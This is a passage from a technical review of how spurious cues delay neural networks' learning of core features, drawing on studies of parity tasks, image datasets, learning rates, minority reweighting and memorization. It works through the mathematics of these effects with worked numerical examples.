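| 0.9 | 2.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.95 | 5.0 times | 4.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.99 | 24 times | 19 times | 9.5 times |

These delays were calculated rather than measured, and the calculation is greatly simplified. It treats the network as fitting a cue instantly and relies on initial gradients, which predict total learning times imperfectly. The table still reproduces the main pattern, in which easier cues delay the core feature more and even a cue of nearly equal complexity delays it.

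The estimate also does not rule out a real threshold. For the cue of degree 8, the delay begins only at p = 0.82, where the network starts to fit the cue before the core feature, and grows gradually from there. For the cue of degree 4, the delay begins at p = 0.52 and stays small until p is much higher.

The similar learning times of the two features could also explain why parity runs varied most when the cue was complex. At p = 0.9, the estimated time to fit the degree-8 cue is about 80% of the time the network would need for the core feature. With different random starting weights, the network could sometimes learn the core feature first, without the delay.

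LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem covers only one cue, so it does not compare cues of different difficulty. They nonetheless describe it as a formal proof that easier cues make the core feature emerge more slowly.

### Images and pretrained networks

Photographs are a harder test because nobody can state exactly how complex a feature is, and the supply of examples is limited. Qiu and colleagues used Domino datasets, which combine two images into one example. The core feature was whether a photograph showed a truck or a car. The spurious cue was the class of the second image, which agreed with the label 95% of the time. From easiest to hardest, the cues were handwritten 0s and 1s, handwritten 7s and 9s, and pictures of dresses and coats.

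Harder cues reduced the network's final performance less, in line with the results on bit strings. Core correlation stayed well below 0.9 in these experiments, because there were only 10,000 photographs and the core task is noisy, so the networks never reached the 0.95 that defined learning time for bit strings. The comparison between cues therefore measures final performance, not delay.

A harder Domino dataset used cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the cue. Without a spurious correlation, the final core correlation was 0.70, or 85% accuracy on balanced data. At p = 0.95, it was 0.375, or 69%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 0.55, so the network had learned more about cats and dogs than its predictions showed. This agrees with the finding that a cue of similar difficulty can still do harm, but the result again concerns only final accuracy.

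The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and the background is the cue. At an agreement rate of 0.95, networks that started from random weights did not learn the core feature at all, so their learning time is unknown and could be infinite. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same failure.

Networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs were much less sensitive to the cue's difficulty on Domino than networks without pretraining. Their predictions also followed the cue only weakly throughout training, across a range of agreement rates.

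This may be because the core feature is often available to a pretrained network's last layer from the start, much as it is in the linear models that receive this feature as an input. The slow-down factor may then not apply, since it assumes almost no response to the core feature.

This explanation is an inference from the theory, and Qiu and colleagues did not test it separately. If it is correct, pretrained networks can resist a strong cue even though the same correlation would greatly delay a network that starts from random weights. Experiments with pretrained networks alone would then provide little evidence about how long a network takes to construct a core feature.

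The Domino experiments used Adam by default, so even a complete set of learning times on these images would not cleanly test the formula for plain gradient descent.

### Larger learning rates

Most experiments on the learning rate measure how well the network performs at the end of training. The most extensive are in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, by Melih Barsbey and colleagues. They varied the learning rate and fixed the agreement rate for each dataset, at 0.9 for Qiu and colleagues' parity data and 0.975 for coloured digits. Unless they state otherwise, they trained each network until it classified every training example correctly.

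Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy on test data in which the cue was uninformative, until training became unstable. The size of the effect depended strongly on the network. On coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues report an accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates of about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 points for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and 31 points for the deeper ResNet50.

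In another dataset, the core feature was a photograph from one of ten classes, and the cue was a handwritten digit that matched the class 90% of the time. ResNet18's accuracy ranged from 26% to 48%, depending on the learning rate. A fully connected network's accuracy stayed at about 35%, although in its case the digit matched the class only 75% of the time and the range of learning rates was narrower.

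None of these figures measures learning time. Each dataset had a fixed agreement rate p, so the results also cannot show whether a large learning rate shortens the delay by the same factor at every p or slows its growth as p approaches 1.

Barsbey and colleagues offer a mechanism relevant to the delay. At a high learning rate, the network's outputs grow quickly, so it follows the cue with high confidence, even on minority examples, where the cue is wrong. In Proposition 1, they multiply all outputs of a cue-following network by a factor k. As k increases, the loss on minority examples grows in proportion to k while the loss on majority examples shrinks exponentially, so the minority examples come to dominate the loss.

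In the small model, this overconfidence helps the core feature only indirectly, through the cue's own gradient. At p = 0.975, the best cue weight is 3.7. If a large step doubles it to 7.3, the minority supplies about 97% of the core feature's gradient, but the total falls by roughly half because the majority contributes almost nothing. The cue's gradient, which is zero at the best weight, then pulls the cue weight strongly back down. If the next large step takes the cue weight below 3.7, it causes the kind of reset described earlier, which briefly raises the core feature's gradient.

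Two results fit this account. Across several image datasets, the networks with the highest final accuracy were those in which minority examples had at some point made up the largest share of a batch's loss. On coloured digits, with a learning rate of 0.1, the network's early reliance on the cue faded as minority examples came to dominate the loss. Both results are correlational, and a high learning rate changes many other aspects of training.

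The benefit of a high learning rate may depend mainly on the early part of training. When Barsbey and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value after 1,000 steps on coloured digits, higher starting rates still gave the same kind of improvement. Results with Adam were similar. Higher learning rates also improved accuracy on the worst-classified group when a pretrained image network was trained on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the cue for gender. Pretraining and a high learning rate can therefore both reduce reliance on the cue, although these experiments do not show how much time either saves.

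## What the contradicting examples contribute

Qiu and colleagues lengthened the delay by making minority examples rarer. One can try to shorten it by giving those examples more weight, drawing them more often or presenting them earlier. These changes leave the core feature and the cue the same, so they show how much of the delay comes from the minority's small share of training.

### More weight for each minority example

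Suppose the loss on each minority example counts w times. The minority's total weight rises from q to wq, and the best cue-only classifier becomes the one for a dataset with agreement rate

p′ = p/(p + wq).

In a set of 10,000 photographs at p = 0.99, a weight of 10 makes the 100 minority photographs count as 1,000, against 9,900 for the majority. This lowers the effective agreement rate to about 0.91 and the predicted delay, 1/(4p′(1 − p′)), from 25 times to 3 times. A weight of p/q = 99 balances the groups and removes the predicted delay. Larger weights make the cue misleading in the opposite direction, and at w = 980 the predicted delay is again 3 times.

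Much of the gain from upweighting the minority examples comes through the majority examples. When the network has fitted the cue, each group contributes 0.0099 to the push on the core feature. Giving each minority example a weight of 10, then rescaling all example weights to average 1, initially raises the minority's contribution to 0.091 and leaves the majority's near 0.009. The cue's best weight then falls from 4.6 to 2.3, so the classifier becomes less confident on the majority. Once the cue's weight has settled, each group contributes 0.083.

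The exact linear solution gives a similar answer without assuming a fitted cue. If the weights are not rescaled, the minority margin at time t becomes F(2wqt), so it reaches any given level in exactly 1/w of the time. Under exponential loss at p = 0.99, a weight of 10 cuts the time needed to reach a minority margin of 1 from 86 to 8.6.

### The cost in gradient noise

A larger gradient speeds up learning only if the noise does not obscure it. No experiment described here measures this trade-off, but it can be calculated under the fitted-cue assumption.

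Each example's gradient for the rest of the network is its residual times a term that depends on the input. On average this term points towards the core feature, but most of it is random. The useful signal is therefore proportional to the average residual, 2pq. If the random part is equally large in both groups, the variance of the noise is proportional to the average squared residual, p·q² + q·p² = pq.

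With no correlation, these two quantities are 1/2 and 1/4. A fitted cue therefore multiplies both the signal and the noise variance by 4pq. Averaging over N examples divides the noise variance by N, so the number of fresh examples needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the noise variance divided by the squared signal. It grows as

4pq/(4pq)² = 1/(4pq).

At p = 0.99, the network needs about 25 times as many fresh examples as with no correlation. If the noise had stayed constant while the signal shrank, the network would have needed about 640 times as many, the square of that factor before rounding.

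The number of minority examples the model needs changes much less than the total number of examples. If learning takes N₀ examples with no correlation, the cue is wrong in half of them, so N₀/2 are minority examples. With a correlation, learning takes N₀/(4pq) examples, of which a fraction q, or N₀/(4p), are minority examples. This number falls only from N₀/2 to about N₀/4 as p rises from 0.5 towards 1. In online training, most of the delay is therefore spent waiting for enough minority examples to arrive.

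The minority examples that contradict the cue arrive irregularly. At q = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains none about 53% of the time, exactly one 34% of the time and more than one 13% of the time. In the small model with a fitted cue, a batch with no minority examples raises the core weight and the cue weight with a gradient of 0.01 each. A batch with one minority example raises the core weight with a gradient of 0.025 and lowers the cue weight with a gradient of 0.006. The core weight rises in every batch, while the cue weight fluctuates around its best value.

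Larger weights do not reduce the number of fresh examples needed. At p = 0.99 and w = 10, once the cue weight has settled, the weighted residual of every example in both groups is 8.4 times its original value. For the part of the network learning the core feature, reweighting then has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 8.4. Signal and noise grow by the same factor, so their ratio per example does not change. Keeping the noise over the whole run at its original level would require batches of about 540 examples instead of 64.

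Drawing minority examples more often gives the same average gradient with less noise. The table compares the two methods at p = 0.99. Noise is the typical size of the random part of one example's gradient, relative to its size in ordinary training.

| Minority weight w | Effective agreement p′ | Predicted delay | Noise with larger weights | Noise with more frequent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 25 times | 1 | 1 |
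| 5 | 0.95 | 5.5 times | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.0 times | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 1.4 times | 18 | 4.2 |
| 99 | 0.50 | none | 25 | 5.0 |

Drawing minority examples more often requires a supply of them, however. At p = 0.99, balancing a fresh stream by discarding majority examples keeps only one example in 50. Learning then takes 50 times as many fresh examples as it would with no correlation. It takes twice as many as ordinary training, because the discarded examples would have supplied half of the gradient. Repeating old minority examples avoids this waste, but a large network may memorise them.

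### Changing the order

Someone with a limited number of minority examples can use them in balanced batches at the start of training. By the same calculation, this takes N₀/2 minority examples, about twice as many as spreading them evenly through training at p = 0.99, but 1/25 as many steps. The progressive schedule of Deng and colleagues also begins with a balanced subset.

Balanced data can also help at the end of training. Qiu and colleagues compared the last-layer weights attached to core neurons with those attached to cue neurons, before and after retraining that layer. In their parity networks, the core weights were on average 1.6 times as large as the cue weights before retraining. The ratio rose to 3.6 after retraining on data with the original correlation and to 57 after retraining on balanced data. In the staircase networks, it rose from 1.8 to 2.1 with the original correlation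 and to 17 with balanced data.

Retraining the last layer on balanced groups removes the network's reliance on the cue. This fits the formula for the best cue weight, log(p/q), which is zero when the groups are balanced. But this retraining can only use what the earlier layers already represent, so it doesn't shorten the time the network needs to learn the core feature.

### Copying examples without adding information

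Collecting new minority photographs makes the minority more frequent and also adds new images that the classifier has to fit. Nagarajan and colleagues separated these two effects by copying examples already in the dataset.

The experiment started with 30,000 images of handwritten digits, split into two classes of five digits each. Two versions of every image were made, with an added image channel as the cue. The cue agreed with the label in one version and contradicted it in the other, so the control set of 60,000 images had no correlation between cue and label. Copies of the agreeing images were then added until these outnumbered the contradicting ones 10 to 1, which gave 330,000 images and an agreement rate of 0.91.

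The copies add no new points, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. If a network trained with the copies relies more on the cue, the cause must be how often the examples occur. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the fully connected network trained with the copies was indeed less accurate than the control network when they changed the strength of the cue and reversed its correlation with the label.

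The result was similar for a ResNet on photographs in ten classes, with a coloured line as the cue. Here the control network was not completely robust to changes in the cue either, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

Copying the majority examples increases their weight, which is the reverse of reweighting toward the minority. The fitted-cue formula predicts that core learning will be about 3 times slower at a 10-to-1 ratio than on balanced data. The experiment supports the direction of this prediction but cannot confirm its size, because it measured reliance on the cue after training rather than learning time.

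Nagarajan and colleagues did follow the time course in a smaller experiment. They trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from personal attributes, with use of public transport as the cue. They built two datasets of 500 rows, each with the same number of distinct people in the majority and minority groups, and duplicated majority rows to raise that group's share to 75% in one and 85% in the other. Over up to 10,000 epochs, the cue's share of the weights fell towards its final value more slowly in the dataset with the larger majority.

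However, reweighting cannot fix every failure. When the training sample instead had 581 majority rows and only 10 minority rows, even the max-margin classifier relied on the cue. It classified 99.5% of majority test rows correctly but only 57.2% of minority test rows. Copying the 10 minority rows would not change this classifier.

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend a different remedy for each problem. Oversampling the minority removes the slowdown caused by its lower frequency. For the geometric problem, they propose a classifier that must achieve larger margins on the minority than on the majority. Both remedies require knowing which examples belong to the minority.

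### Identifying the minority from early outputs

Datasets rarely come with such group labels. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) showed that a network's outputs early in training can reveal the groups. They analysed a two-layer network trained with squared loss on inputs that each consist of a core vector, a cue vector and random noise.

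At the start of training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. Theorem 4.1 shows that the contributions of both features to the output grow in proportion to the number of steps. The cue's contribution is also proportional to its squared length and to the difference between how often it appears in the two classes. With two equally large classes, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's is

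(2p − 1) × (length of the cue vector)²/(length of the core vector)².

The cue's early contribution therefore grows linearly with the correlation, 2p − 1, as in the first step of the linear model.

Within each class, the cue moves the outputs of majority examples towards the correct label and those of minority examples away from it. Corollary 4.2 shows that the groups become separable by their outputs for nearly all training examples, provided that the majority group is larger than the minority group by enough that noise does not obscure the difference. The groups can be separable even when the network classifies the minority correctly. In the small model with equal scales, cows on grass and cows on sand both receive positive outputs at first, but at p = 0.99 the outputs for cows on grass are 99 times as large.

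Yang and colleagues used this result in a method called Spare. It trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters the outputs within each class, then draws examples from small clusters more often in a second training run. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-classified group, with Spare's results averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Spare | Balancing with the true groups |
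|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 91.6% | 86.3% |
| Faces, with gender as the cue for hair colour | 47.7% | 90.3% | 85.0% |
| Cars, with two cues | 28.4% | 76.9% | 73.9% |

Once Spare had changed the sampling, the network learned the coloured digits even though colour agreed with the label on 99.5% of them. Spare also did better than balancing with the true groups, so identifying the groups correctly cannot be its only advantage. Yang and colleagues used pretrained networks on three of the four datasets and chose the epoch for clustering using validation data with group labels. In a further experiment, they trained a network from scratch on ImageNet photographs and took the clusters at epoch 8.

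### When noise keeps the core feature unlearned

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which the network ignores the core feature in a second phase, when the linear approximation has converged. It depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio R, which is the standard deviation of the noise along the feature divided by the feature's length. Theorem 4.3 bounds the core feature's contribution to the output on majority examples by

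√2 × R_cue/R_core,

plus small terms. The cue dominates if R_cue is far below both R_core and 1. If the cue is ten times less noisy than the core feature, for instance, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14, on a scale where the label is 1.

The theorem requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, and it describes the network only at the end of this phase. Yang and colleagues argue that the cue remains influential afterwards because the loss on the majority is already close to zero, but the theorem does not prove this.

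A calculation in the small model shows why the minority's share matters here. Suppose the loss is squared, the cue has no noise and the core feature has noise of variance R². The core weight then converges to

4pq/(4pq + R²).

With R = 0.3, the noise reverses the sign of the core feature on only about 0.04% of examples. At p = 0.9 the core weight still converges to 0.80, but at p = 0.99 it converges to only 0.31 and the cue weight to 0.68. The linear classifier then gets almost all minority examples wrong, however long it trains. A small amount of noise in the core feature can therefore turn a long delay into a permanent failure, much as the ridge penalty did. Increasing the minority's weight raises 4pq to 4p′(1 − p′), so in this model it changes the final classifier as well as the speed of learning.

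### Groups that learn at different speeds

The minority's share of the data does not always determine how fast a classifier learns the minority. Jain and colleagues generalised their two-cluster model by giving each cluster, or group, its own labelling rule, variance and share of the data. The groups need not be divided by whether a cue is right, so a group's share is not the same as q.

When both groups have the same centre and similar labelling rules, the classifier initially learns the higher-variance group faster. The ratio of the initial learning speeds is close to the ratio of the groups' standard deviations, regardless of each group's share of the data. Late in training, the classifier favours the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. A small group with high variance can therefore have the lower loss at first and the higher loss at the end.

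If the groups have different centres, training can begin with an additional phase in which the classifier favours the larger and less variable group, whose labels are easier to predict from its centre. The classifier then favours the more variable group and may finally return to the first. Jain and colleagues observed such reversals in two-layer networks trained to detect rotated digits. With photographs, changing the groups' shares barely affected the learning curves until late in training.

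In the two-feature model, by contrast, the share matters from the first step because, with equal scales, training on majority examples leaves the minority margins unchanged. In the model of Jain and colleagues, the groups have similar labelling rules, so training on either group also helps the other. Extra weight on a group therefore matters most when training on the other examples does not improve the classifier's performance on that group.

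These reversals also make minority examples harder to find. The group with the higher loss at one epoch may have the lower loss at another, and Jain and colleagues warn that methods that rely on the early stages of learning may pick the wrong examples.

### When early identification fails

Identifying the minority early works best when the network learns the cue long before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested Spare and Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network briefly and then gives more weight to the examples it misclassified. They evaluated each method by its Jaccard score, the number of examples in both the predicted and the true minority divided by the number in at least one of them.

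Both methods found most of the minority in parity tasks, where the cue is learned quickly and alone. They failed on a staircase task with a 10-input cue and a 14-input core feature, where the network learns the two together. They also failed on the harder Domino dataset, with cats and dogs as the core feature. In each case, the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch.

Training on the inferred groups gave worse results than ordinary training. On the staircase task, ordinary training reached a core correlation of 0.56, while four methods for selecting minority examples ended between −0.31 and 0.28. On the Domino images, ordinary training reached 0.375, and the same four methods ended between −0.22 and 0.15.

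Simple mistakes in identification do not explain such large losses. Suppose p = 0.9 and a method selects 10% of the data, two thirds of which are minority examples, so its Jaccard score is 0.5. If the errors are random, giving the selected examples a weight of 9 still lowers the effective agreement rate to 0.65, which would remove nearly all of the predicted delay.

The errors are probably not random, because a network that has partly learned the core feature misclassifies some majority examples on which its partial version of that feature fails. In a 14-input staircase, the first input alone matches the label on about 60% of strings. If a network relied on that input alone, doubling the weight of its errors would make the input disagree with the label more often than match it. Training on the reweighted data would then steer the next network away from the first step in learning the core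 feature. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for core correlations below zero, which random errors in identifying the minority would not produce.

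## Dataset size, the number of contradicting examples and memorization

Online training keeps supplying new minority examples, so the networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the core feature even at p = 0.99. A fixed dataset of n examples has only nq minority examples, and training repeats them every epoch. With 10,000 photographs and p = 0.999, that is about 10 photographs. A large network can fit each one using details such as a torn ear or an odd shadow, without learning what a cow looks like.

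Once the model memorizes the minority examples, later training proceeds much as if they had been deleted. Nothing then limits the weight on the spurious cue, so the residual on the majority examples shrinks too.

Under squared loss, the residuals then shrink exponentially and the core feature stops growing. Under logistic loss, the residuals fall roughly as 1/t. If a network's core component grows at a rate proportional to the residuals, it then grows as a power of the training time instead of exponentially. If that power is 1, growing another thousandfold takes about a thousand times as long as training has already lasted, so for practical purposes the network never learns the core feature.

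### Competition for the minority's residual

The small linear model can include memorization if each training example gets its own extra input coordinate, which has size m for that example and is zero for all others. This coordinate represents details that no other photograph shares, so a weight on it raises only that example's margin.

Each example supplies 1/n of the average gradient, so its private coordinate adds m²/n times its residual to the growth of its margin. With both shared features coded as ±1, the equations for the majority margin u and the minority margin v become

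du/dt = (2p + m²/n)·r(u)

dv/dt = (2q + m²/n)·r(v).

In the second equation, the term 2q comes from the shared weights, which also help with new minority examples. The term m²/n is memorization. The two terms keep the same ratio throughout training, so the share of the minority's training margin that carries over to new minority examples is always

2nq/(2nq + m²).

This share depends on n and q only through the number of minority examples, nq, and is the same for every loss. With m² = 100, it is 17% for 10 minority examples, 67% for 100 and 95% for 1,000. Under squared loss the training margin stops at 1, so with 10 minority examples the margin on a new cow on sand never exceeds 0.17, and the learning time for any higher threshold is infinite.

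Under squared loss, a model without private coordinates would also reach exactly the same final core and cue weights if trained with a ridge penalty of λ = m²/n. Memorization therefore limits the core weight in the same way as the penalty discussed earlier.

### Two ways to fit the same data

When the two features have equal scales, the classifier still gets new minority examples right, though with a small margin. A cue of larger scale can leave it permanently wrong. Suppose the cue takes the values ±B and the core feature still takes ±1. The classifier can fit the training set in two ways:

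- **Core feature alone.** A core weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1. The squared length of the weights is 1.
- **Cue plus memorization.** A cue weight of 1/B gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1. Each minority example then needs another 2 from its private coordinate, which takes a weight of 2/m. The squared length is 1/B² + 4nq/m².

The second way needs smaller weights when

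nq < (m²/4)·(1 − 1/B²).

With m² = 100 and B = 2, the threshold is about 19 minority examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

Starting from zero, gradient descent on squared loss converges to the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of 1. In this model, these weights also form the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent on logistic loss approaches in direction. The solution mixes the two strategies, and it gets new minority examples right only if

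4npq > m²·(2p − 1 − 1/B²).

Near p = 1, this gives the same threshold as the simple comparison. The table below uses squared loss with m² = 100 and B = 2. Its last column gives the time when the classifier starts to get new minority examples right.

| Minority examples, nq | Agreement rate p | Dataset size n | Final margin on new minority examples | Time until correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 100 | −0.10 | never |
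| 10 | 0.99 | 1,000 | −0.20 | never |
| 10 | 0.999 | 10,000 | −0.21 | never |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.62 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 100,000 | 0.62 | 161 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100,000 | 0.95 | 15 |

With 100 minority examples, lowering the minority fraction from 10% to 0.1% barely changes the final margin, but the classifier takes a hundred times as long to become correct. In this model, whether the classifier succeeds depends on the number of minority examples rather than their fraction, which determines how long it takes.

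Perfect training accuracy does not mean that the classifier has learned the core feature. With 10,000 examples and p = 0.99, the classifier gets every training example right from time 11 but new minority examples only from time 16, a mild case of learning the core feature after fitting the training data. At p = 0.999, it reaches perfect training accuracy at time 36 but never gets new minority examples right.

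Memorization is unusually clean in this model because the private details of different examples never overlap. The core feature is also given as an input. A network that has to construct this feature could memorize the minority examples before the core component grows noticeably, so it may need more of them than this threshold implies.

### Geometric skew

In Nagarajan and colleagues' account, a classifier fits individual photographs through the same high-dimensional encoding that carries the core feature, because photographs have no separate coordinate for each image. They compare two weight vectors on that encoding, neither of which uses the cue. The first, w_all, is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the second, w_min, is the shortest that does so for the minority examples alone. Geometric skew is the difference between their lengths.

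Their Theorem 1 covers any of their easy-to-learn tasks with a cue of scale 1. In its informal version, the max-margin classifier's cue weight w_sp satisfies

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

If fitting the minority takes 1% of the length needed for the whole dataset, the cue weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue lowers a majority example's margin by twice the cue weight (2w_sp), so an example with a margin of 1 becomes misclassified when the cue weight exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees a cue weight above 0.5 when the ratio of the two lengths is below 1/16. When the ratio is 0.9, the cue weight is at most 0.11.

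The theorem is much less informative between these extremes. At a ratio of 1/4, it allows any cue weight from 0 to 3. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not aim for tight bounds. The exact version in their appendix has a weaker lower bound unless the cue's scale or the length of the core-only weights is large. It also uses a slightly different w_min, which must classify the remaining training examples correctly as well.

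The argument depends on the observation that fitting more examples takes larger weights, which they do not explain. They measured this on handwritten digits encoded by 50,000 random features, with datasets of up to 6,400 images, and found the same for two classes of photographs. They suspect that larger datasets contain rarer and harder examples. In neural networks, the distance the weights moved from their starting values also grew with the dataset, although it levelled off in a run with a decaying learning rate.

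As the correlation strengthens, the minority shrinks and becomes easier to fit, so the lower bound on the cue weight approaches 1. Whether the number or the fraction of minority examples matters depends on how the length required to fit them grows.

If the length grows as a power γ of the number of examples, the ratio of the two lengths is q^γ, which doesn't depend on the dataset size. Collecting more data at the same agreement rate would therefore not reduce the skew. With γ = ½, the ratio falls below 1/16 when the minority makes up less than 0.4% of the data.

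If the growth levels off, however, the ratio approaches 1 once the minority is large enough to reach the flat part of the curve. This happens in the model with private coordinates, where fitting N examples without the cue requires weights of squared length N/(N + m²). When m² = 100, the squared length is 0.09 for 10 examples, 0.50 for 100 and 0.99 for 10,000. The count therefore determines the outcome in that model. The measurements by Nagarajan and colleagues show that the length grows, but not that it eventually stops growing.

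An image experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests that a model can rely on a spurious feature even when many training examples contradict it. They added a coloured line to photographs from ten classes. The line matched the class in half of the training pictures and a random other class in the rest. A ResNet still lost at least 10% in accuracy when the lines changed at test time. They attribute this to the increasing difficulty of fitting more photographs, though their theorem covers only linear classifiers.

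Minority examples can also disappear when no single cue is reliable. Suppose an image contains many independent cues that each agree with the label 60% of the time. A standard concentration bound shows that about 700 such cues are enough for their sum to match the label on all 10,000 training examples with 99% probability, which leaves the combined cue with no minority examples. A dataset ten times larger would need only about 115 more cues, so additional data does little to prevent this. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse this case separately because their easy-to-learn tasks allow only a single cue with two values.

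### When the core feature is noisy

Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish their explanation from earlier ones in which the core feature does not fully determine the label. They include *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) among the earlier ones. An overparameterized model has enough parameters to fit its training examples individually.

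When the core feature is noisy, even an ideal classifier uses the cue. If both features equal the label plus Gaussian noise, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance. (The appendix of Nagarajan and colleagues gives the inverse standard deviation, but the conclusion is the same.) With a noise variance of 0.25 for the core feature and 1 for the cue, the core feature gets four times the cue's weight. The cue's share of the weight approaches zero only as the core feature's noise does.

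Noise also changes the comparison between the two ways of fitting a dataset. Suppose that the core feature is wrong on a fraction ε of the examples. A classifier that relies on it must now memorise nε examples, while one that relies on the cue must memorise nq. Relying on the cue takes smaller weights when

n(q − ε) < (m²/4)·(1 − 1/B²).

If the core feature is wrong less often than the cue, enough data still favours the core feature. With q = 1% and ε = 0.5%, this takes about 3,750 examples, twice as many as without noise. But if the core feature is wrong more often than the cue, the cue is favoured at every dataset size. With q = 1% and ε = 2%, a model trained on 10,000 examples must memorise 100 of them if it relies on the cue and 200 if it relies on the core feature, and this difference grows with the size of the dataset.

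When the core feature is noisy, the fraction q therefore matters even in a very large dataset. The earlier calculation with Gaussian noise in the core feature gave a similar result, since the final core weight depended on 4pq and the noise variance but not on n.

Qiu and colleagues point out that two common language benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, do not separate the core feature cleanly from the cue. In MultiNLI, a model must judge how one sentence relates to another, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic. Removing a negative word, which serves as the cue, can change a sentence's meaning, and even human annotators can find the labels ambiguous. On such data, a large number of counterexamples may not be enough if they remain a small fraction of the dataset.

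### Finite datasets of bit strings

Qiu and colleagues repeated their online experiments with fixed datasets. They used 20,000 strings to compare parity cues of different degrees, 40,000 to compare agreement rates for parities, and 60,000 for a staircase task. In the parity experiments, many runs settled at a low core correlation. A stronger spurious correlation lowered final performance on both parities and staircases.

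The contrast with online training indicates that the network's architecture was not the obstacle. At p = 0.99, a dataset of 40,000 strings contains 400 minority examples. An online run draws 400 new ones every four epochs.

Final performance on finite parity datasets also depended heavily on the random starting weights. A network that starts with an unusually small core component only needs more time in online training, but on a finite dataset it may fit the remaining examples in some other way before the core feature emerges. Differences in learning time would then lead to differences in final accuracy. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

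Memorization may not explain every failed run. A network with 20 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has only about 2,200 parameters. Recording which 1% of 20,000 strings contradict the cue takes about 1,600 bits, while recording which 10% contradict it takes about 9,400. If each parameter can store a few bits, the network could plausibly memorize the contradicting strings when they make up 1% of the data, but perhaps not when they make up 10%.

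Sampling error is another possible explanation. Near initialization, the core feature's gradient on a finite dataset contains random errors that are the same in every epoch, so more training cannot average them out. By the noise calculation for a fitted cue, n examples at agreement rate p give about as strong a signal as 4npq uncorrelated examples, where q = 1 − p. The 40,000 strings are therefore equivalent to about 14,400 uncorrelated strings at p = 0.9, but only about 1,600 at p = 0.99. Near p = 1, the equivalent number is roughly 4nq, so it again depends on the number of minority examples.

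Qiu and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that a spurious cue increases both the number of examples and the time needed to learn the core feature.

On the staircase task where the methods for identifying the minority failed, the final core correlation was 0.76, or 88% accuracy on balanced data, when the dataset had 60,000 strings and no spurious correlation. At p = 0.9, it was 0.56, or 78% accuracy, even though the dataset contained about 6,000 minority examples. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the core correlation only to 0.62, so most of the loss came from what the network had learned to represent, not from how much weight the last layer gave to the cue.

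Even without a cue, 60,000 examples were too few for the network to learn the core feature fully, and adding the cue made this shortage worse. In the example with 10 memorised photographs, by contrast, only the minority is too small.

### Early learning and the choice of examples

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a theory of early training to decide which examples to keep. Its Theorem 1 gives the core feature a strength β_c and the cue a strength β_s. At the start of training, the core feature raises the margin of every example at the rate β_c/2. The cue raises majority margins and lowers minority margins at the rate β_s(2p − 1)/2. If

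β_s(2p − 1) > β_c,

the average margin on minority examples is negative for some initial period, and their loss is higher than at the start.

The dataset size n cancels out of this condition, so the fraction alone determines whether the network initially moves in the wrong direction. The theorem gives no minimum length for this initial period and does not describe what happens afterwards. It assumes that

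- the network is wide enough to behave like a model that is linear in its parameters,
- its starting outputs average zero,
- separate sets of parameters process the core feature and the cue, and
- each feature has the same strength in every example.

These assumptions also exclude memorization. The theorem's model matches the small model with private coordinates when m = 0, β_c = 1 and β_s = B². Even with private coordinates, memorization would hardly affect the first steps. With 10,000 examples, p = 0.999, m² = 100 and B = 2, the minority margin initially changes at a rate of about −1.5, and memorization contributes only +0.005 to this rate. Memorization becomes important after the network has fitted the cue, when learning from the shared features is slow. The fraction of contradicting examples can therefore determine how training begins even if the later stages depend on their number.

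A second version of the theory lets the strengths vary between examples. A minority example's loss initially rises if its cue is strong enough relative to its core feature. The network is likely to fit such examples late and might therefore memorize them, but the theory does not cover that stage of training.

The method built on this theory scores each example by its total loss over training, which takes less computation than measuring how much a network memorises the example and serves as a substitute for it. The method trains one network to learn the cue by emphasising the examples with the lowest loss. It then trains a second network with the first network's log-probabilities added to its outputs, so that the second network mainly learns what the cue doesn't explain. Each example therefore gets separate difficulty scores for its cue and its core feature.

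Training a network in the ordinary way on a selected 10% of Waterbirds improved its accuracy on the worst-classified group by 11.33%. A subset cannot contain more minority examples than the full dataset, so their number alone cannot explain the gain. The improvement must come from a better balance between the groups, from the particular examples that remain, or from both.

The same paper describes a result from *Severing spurious correlations with data pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025), which examines the particular examples more directly. With group labels assumed known, they removed a small fraction of the examples that carried the cue, choosing those whose core features were hard to learn. Accuracy on the worst-classified group improved significantly, even though the removal left the number of minority examples unchanged and barely altered their fraction.

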